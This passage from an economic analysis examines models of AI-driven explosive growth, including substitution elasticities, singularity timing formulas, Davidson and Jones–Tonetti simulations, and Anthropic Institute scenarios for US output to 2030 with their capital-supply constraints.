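| 0.61 | GATE | 100 times |
| 1 | The 13 percent threshold | no limit |

GATE's setting is a ρ of −0.65, which corresponds to a σ of 0.61.

Jones and Tonetti base their choice partly on studies of how readily firms replace labor with capital. They cite a review that favors an average elasticity of 0.3 and two more recent estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They argue that σ must be lower than these estimates. When machines become cheaper, firms use more of them for tasks already automated and also automate new tasks. The studies measure both responses together, but σ covers only the first. This argument also counts against GATE's value, which comes from studies of capital and labor too. Jones and Tonetti also cite the falling income share of computers. If σ were constant and above 1, that share would have risen as computing became cheaper, unless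 something else pushed it down.

The evidence for σ = 0.5 is weaker than its wide use suggests. Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed this value in a 2022 paper, and Korinek and colleagues trace it to an estimate for only three broad groups of occupations. They also note that some occupation-based estimates are above 1. If σ were above 1, partial automation could sustain explosive growth.

Past data may never settle the question, because different values of σ predict similar results for the moderate changes that economists can observe. Suppose a third of the economy's tasks become twice as productive. The effect on output is much the same whether σ is 0.5 or 1, but it becomes completely different if those tasks become infinitely productive:

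| σ | Output gain if a third of tasks become twice as productive | If they become infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 24% | 238% |
| 1 | 26% | no limit |

Because the difference in the middle column is small, a researcher could easily mistake a σ of 0.75 for 1 and predict unlimited gains when the true gain is 238 percent.

For the same reason, σ matters little in models where AI improves tasks by a moderate amount. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI makes the affected work about 2.2 times as productive by 2030. With full employment, their equations give output 42, 43 or 46 percent higher than it would be without AI, for σ of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75 respectively. Their prediction of 15 percent growth depends much more on how quickly people adopt AI than on σ.

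The elasticity may also be higher for AI than for earlier machines. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 even for two instances of the same task, so in their model a contract reviewed by AI is a poor substitute for one reviewed by a lawyer. That value seems too low. If AI reviews contracts well and cheaply, clients can also send it the ones that lawyers review now, as long as they trust it and the law allows it. Over longer periods, firms can also redesign work to avoid a scarce task, as automatic elevators removed the need for operators. Jones and Tonetti treat such changes as new ways of doing an old task, so in their model redesign counts as faster automation and leaves σ unchanged.

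But σ could be lower at extreme levels of automation. Firms automate the easy tasks first, and the tasks that remain after 95 percent are automated may be those for which people accept no substitute. The usual models use the same elasticity for every pair of tasks at every level of automation. The historical data include no economy in which machines did almost all of today's work.

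## How soon growth would reach 20 to 30 percent

An economy can satisfy the explosion condition and still be generations away from 30 percent growth. The condition requires each round of feedback to be larger than the last, but a round could take a month or 20 years. How soon growth reaches 30 percent depends heavily on how fast technology and output are already growing when the process starts.

### Simulations that start with fast technical progress

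Davidson and colleagues simulate their network of technologies at several levels of automation. The table shows how long three of these runs take to reach a singularity, along with the left side of the explosion condition, which has to exceed 1:

| Tasks that AI does | Strength of the feedback | Years until a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | about 16 |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | about 9 |
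| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 |

(The text of the paper reverses the first two dates. The caption to its chart must be right, because more automation brings the singularity sooner.)

The third run has weaker feedback than the second but finishes three years earlier. More of its feedback goes through software, which improves fastest, so each round of feedback takes less time.

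These dates are early partly because AI takes over its share of tasks on the first day of the simulation. The six years therefore begin when AI already does all software research and 5 percent of the work in the other sectors. If it took ten years to reach that point, the singularity would be about 16 years away.

The other main reason is that technology is already improving quickly on the first day. Software efficiency grows by 110 percent a year, doubling every 11 months. Hardware improves by 37 percent a year, doubling in a little over two years. With both improvements, a fixed budget can run 2.9 times as much AI labor each year as the year before. After six years, it could run about 570 times as much, even if progress never accelerated and nobody spent more on chips.

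If technology and the rest of the economy started out growing half as fast, each round of feedback would take about twice as long, so the six years would become roughly 12 and the 16 years roughly 32. Software could realistically start out that much slower, since estimates of its yearly improvement range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. The simulated economy also reinvests 66 percent of its output, far more than any real economy does.

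These runs are least reliable in the last stage before the singularity. Trammell objects that some research has to happen in sequence. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also presents this objection, which matters most when the number of AI researchers is rising toward infinity. It matters less for whether growth reaches 30 percent, because that happens earlier.

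### Estimating the date from the strength of the feedback

Jones and Tonetti offer a simple way to estimate the date from their feedback index Φ, which has to be above 1 for growth to explode. They simplify the economy to a single quantity X, which starts at 1 and initially grows at the rate g:

dX/dt = g X^Φ

Dividing both sides by X gives a growth rate of g X^(Φ−1). When Φ is above 1, this rate rises as X rises, and X becomes infinite after

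1 / ((Φ − 1) g) years

In Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Φ is 2.06, growth starts at 4.2 percent, and they calculate a singularity after 23 years (22.5 using the rounded inputs). If growth started at 2.1 percent, the wait would be twice as long.

The same formula shows how much the dates in the previous table depend on their starting values. With a feedback strength of 1.13, as in the run with 15 percent automation, an economy that started at 4.2 percent growth would need more than 180 years to reach a singularity, while the simulation reaches one in 16 years. This comparison is rough because the two models are built differently.

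Jones and Tonetti call the 23 years a rough approximation too, and in their full simulation the singularity takes almost 40 years. Much of the difference comes from the time that extra research takes to raise the level of technology. If capital and automation keep pace with new ideas, their equations simplify to

dg/dt = g × [n + (1 − 1/Φ) g]

where g is now the growth rate of income per person at any moment and n is population growth. With g at 4.2 percent, n at 1 percent and Φ at 2.06, the part in brackets is 3.2 percent. Growth therefore rises by 3.2 percent of itself in the first year, from 4.2 to about 4.3 percent.

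This equation gives growth of 6.0 percent after 10 years and 9.8 percent after 20, close to the full simulation's 6.1 and 9.6 percent. Growth reaches 20 percent after 29 years and 30 percent after 32, and the singularity comes after 38 years. The next table uses the equation to show how long other economies would take to reach 30 percent growth.

| Φ | Starting at 2% growth | Starting at 4.2% | Starting at 10% |
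|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 156 years | 97 years | 43 years |
| 1.5 | 82 years | 44 years | 17 years |
| 2.06 | 62 years | 32 years | 11 years |
| 3 | 51 years | 26 years | 9 years |

All of these economies satisfy the explosion condition. Once Φ is around 2, starting from faster growth shortens the time to 30 percent growth more than strengthening the feedback does. An economy that starts at 2 percent growth would need 37 years to reach 30 percent even if Φ were infinite, because research takes time to improve technology.

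Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, much sooner than this kind of gradual acceleration would produce it. A burst of automation would first have to raise growth to around 10 percent within a few years. The post predicts something close to this, with robots matching human workers by about 2030. The prediction therefore depends more on how soon those robots arrive and how quickly factories can build them than on the strength of the feedback between research and growth.

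Small differences in starting growth become larger over time. In the newer run on Jones's slides, the faster scenario starts at 4.7 percent growth, compared with 4.2 percent in the older run. By 2050, income per person is 23.5 times what it would be with constant growth, instead of 7.4 times. The runs may differ in other ways, but the extra half point explains most of the change in growth by 2040. Starting the equation above at 4.7 percent gives growth of about 12 percent in 2040, compared with 13 percent on the slides.

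### Fast growth without a singularity

Growth can also become very fast without ever exploding, as in Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, where Φ is 0.95 and long-run growth is 19 percent a year. Nobody alive today would see it. Starting from 2 percent, the equation above gives these dates:

| Growth of income per person | Years to reach it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 111 |
| 10% | 225 |
| 15% | 346 |

The acceleration is this slow because, with Φ below 1, growth keeps rising only if the population grows. The 19 percent figure therefore requires the population to grow by 1 percent a year for centuries. If the population grew by half a percent a year, long-run growth would be 9.5 percent, and with a constant population it would be zero.

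Davidson and colleagues give an example in which AI does 10 percent of tasks in every sector. The feedback strength is 0.75, so there is no singularity, but growth still settles at a rate that doubles output every year, more than three times the threshold for explosive growth.

That rate is also far above the 11 percent that the paper's long-run equations give for an economy that would otherwise grow by 3 percent. This is probably because the simulation starts with such rapid progress in software and hardware. Given the paper's returns to research, software can keep improving by 110 percent a year only if research input grows just as fast. If human research effort somehow grew that fast, and hardware research continued its trend, the same equations would give output growth of almost 90 percent a year.

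The number of human software researchers can't double every year for long, so the 11 percent figure is a better guide to the long run. The doubling of output is what the equations imply if recent trends in technology continue.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues start from assumptions about how quickly AI improves and how quickly people adopt it, then calculate the effect on the American economy in each year to 2030.

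The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude, published the study in September 2026. An AI developer benefits when people believe AI will transform the economy. The paper states that the views are the authors' own, and it attaches no probabilities to the scenarios. Readers can change the assumptions in an online version of the model.

The three scenarios roughly cover the range of published predictions:

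| Scenario | Output in 2030, compared with no AI | Similar predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Slightly above Acemoglu's estimate |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Forecasts by banks and consultants in 2023 |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Models of AGI, including GATE |

In the extreme scenario, by 2030 people use AI for 30 percent of all work, or almost half of cognitive work, and it mostly replaces workers instead of helping them. By then the economy is growing 15 percent a year, and labor's share of income has fallen from 60 to 45 percent.

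Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. If the whole 32 percent gain came in the following three years, AI would add nearly 10 percent to output each year.

Growth of 15 percent is below the 20 to 30 percent range, and nothing in the paper suggests that it would last. The growth comes from people handing over cognitive tasks to AI, and it would fade once AI did most of the tasks it could do. The model stops in 2030 mainly because it leaves out robots, which might then take over physical work and keep growth high.

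#### Why research adds so little by 2030

Faster research raises labor productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. The authors call this finding surprising. In their model, research depends partly on physical tasks that AI can't do, so total research effort grows much less than the amount of AI.

A large increase in research that begins in 2028 also has only about three years to have an effect. Even if AI doubled research input overnight, technology would at first improve only twice as fast. In an economy where technology improves by 1.3 percent a year, that would add 1.3 percentage points to annual growth.

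Korinek and colleagues think their estimate of research effects is probably a lower bound. Their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation, so it can't produce the acceleration that Davidson and colleagues describe. (Korinek is an author of both papers.) The 15 percent growth therefore comes almost entirely from AI doing ordinary work.

#### How much depends on the supply of capital

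AI runs on machines, so when firms automate many tasks at once, they compete for the same capital and its rental price rises. AI work then becomes more expensive, and part of the gain from automation goes to the owners of capital. People can build more machines in the long run, but four years may not be long enough to build enough of them.

Korinek and colleagues represent this with a fixed schedule, in which a higher rental price brings a certain amount of additional capital. They don't model how much households save or how long construction takes. The next table solves their equations for the extreme scenario under several versions of the schedule, assuming that everyone who loses a job finds another one:

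| Response of capital to a 1% higher rental price | Extra capital by 2030 | Output gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5% |
| 1% more capital | 39% | 29% |
| 3% more capital | 67% | 43% |
| As much as firms want at today's price | 101% | 58% |

The third row fits the paper's own results. With unemployment added, it gives an output gain close to the published 32 percent.

Capital supply therefore affects this scenario far more than the elasticity σ does. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.75 increases the gain only from 42 to 46 percent. Without additional capital, firms would still need people for many of the tasks that AI could do.

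The American capital stock is worth about 2.5 years of output, so adding 67 percent to it would mean building capital worth about 1.7 years of output. Doing that in four years would take roughly 40 percent of today's output every year, on top of normal investment. Van Nieuwerburgh's projection of investment in American AI data centers averages 3.6 percent of output. The model treats chips, buildings and machinery as a single kind of capital, so it can't be used to estimate how much a fall in chip prices would reduce this cost. Chip prices would have to fall very far to close the gap, so 15 percent growth by 2030 looks unlikely even if AI improves fast enough.

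### What the data of 2026 can tell apart

American growth figures for 2026 can't show which of the three scenarios is under way. In mid-2026, people used AI for an estimated 1.4 percent of all work. Even if that work had become 2.2 times as productive, the savings would be worth only about 0.5 percent of output, and they would have built up over several years. Growth usually varies by more than that from year to year.

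Korinek and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about jobs. AI use has grown rapidly, but its effects on the labor market have been fairly small so far. One would expect this both if AI never has a large economic effect and if the economy is at the very beginning of the extreme scenario.

A year of strong growth would also be hard to interpret. Building a data center counts as output before any AI runs in it. If spending on AI construction and equipment rose from 1 to 2 percent of output in a year, the increase could add as much as one percentage point to growth, minus the value of imported chips. Growth would fall back when spending leveled off, unless the data centers had made the rest of the economy more productive.

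Output per hour of work is a better measure because it is closer to what AI is supposed to change. But it also rises when firms cut hours faster than production, and statisticians often revise it. One year of fast growth wouldn't distinguish the effect of AI from an ordinary upswing. Several years in which productivity grew a percentage point or two faster than before would be much stronger evidence, although the scenarios would already have diverged by then.

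We can learn even less about the very long run from the next few years of data. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, the economy follows almost the same path for 75 years, whatever happens to growth afterwards. Their faster scenario is easier to test because growth is high from the start. If it had begun in 2020, as originally assumed, income per person would be growing by about 5 percent a year in 2026. AI has not visibly raised growth so far, so if that scenario happens, it will have to start later.

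The amount of work people do with AI would separate Anthropic's scenarios sooner than growth would. Suppose it rises by a constant percentage each year from 1.4 percent in 2026 to the level that each scenario assumes for 2030:

| Scenario | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 4% |
| Substantial | 1.4% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 12% |
| Extreme | 1.4% | 3.0% | 6.5% | 30% |

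In 2027, output would differ by only about 0.4 percent between the modest and extreme scenarios, too little to see in the growth figures. But people in the extreme scenario would already be doing about two thirds more work with AI than in the modest one, and almost three times as much by 2028. A survey that asked the same workers every year how much of their work they did with AI could detect a difference that large.
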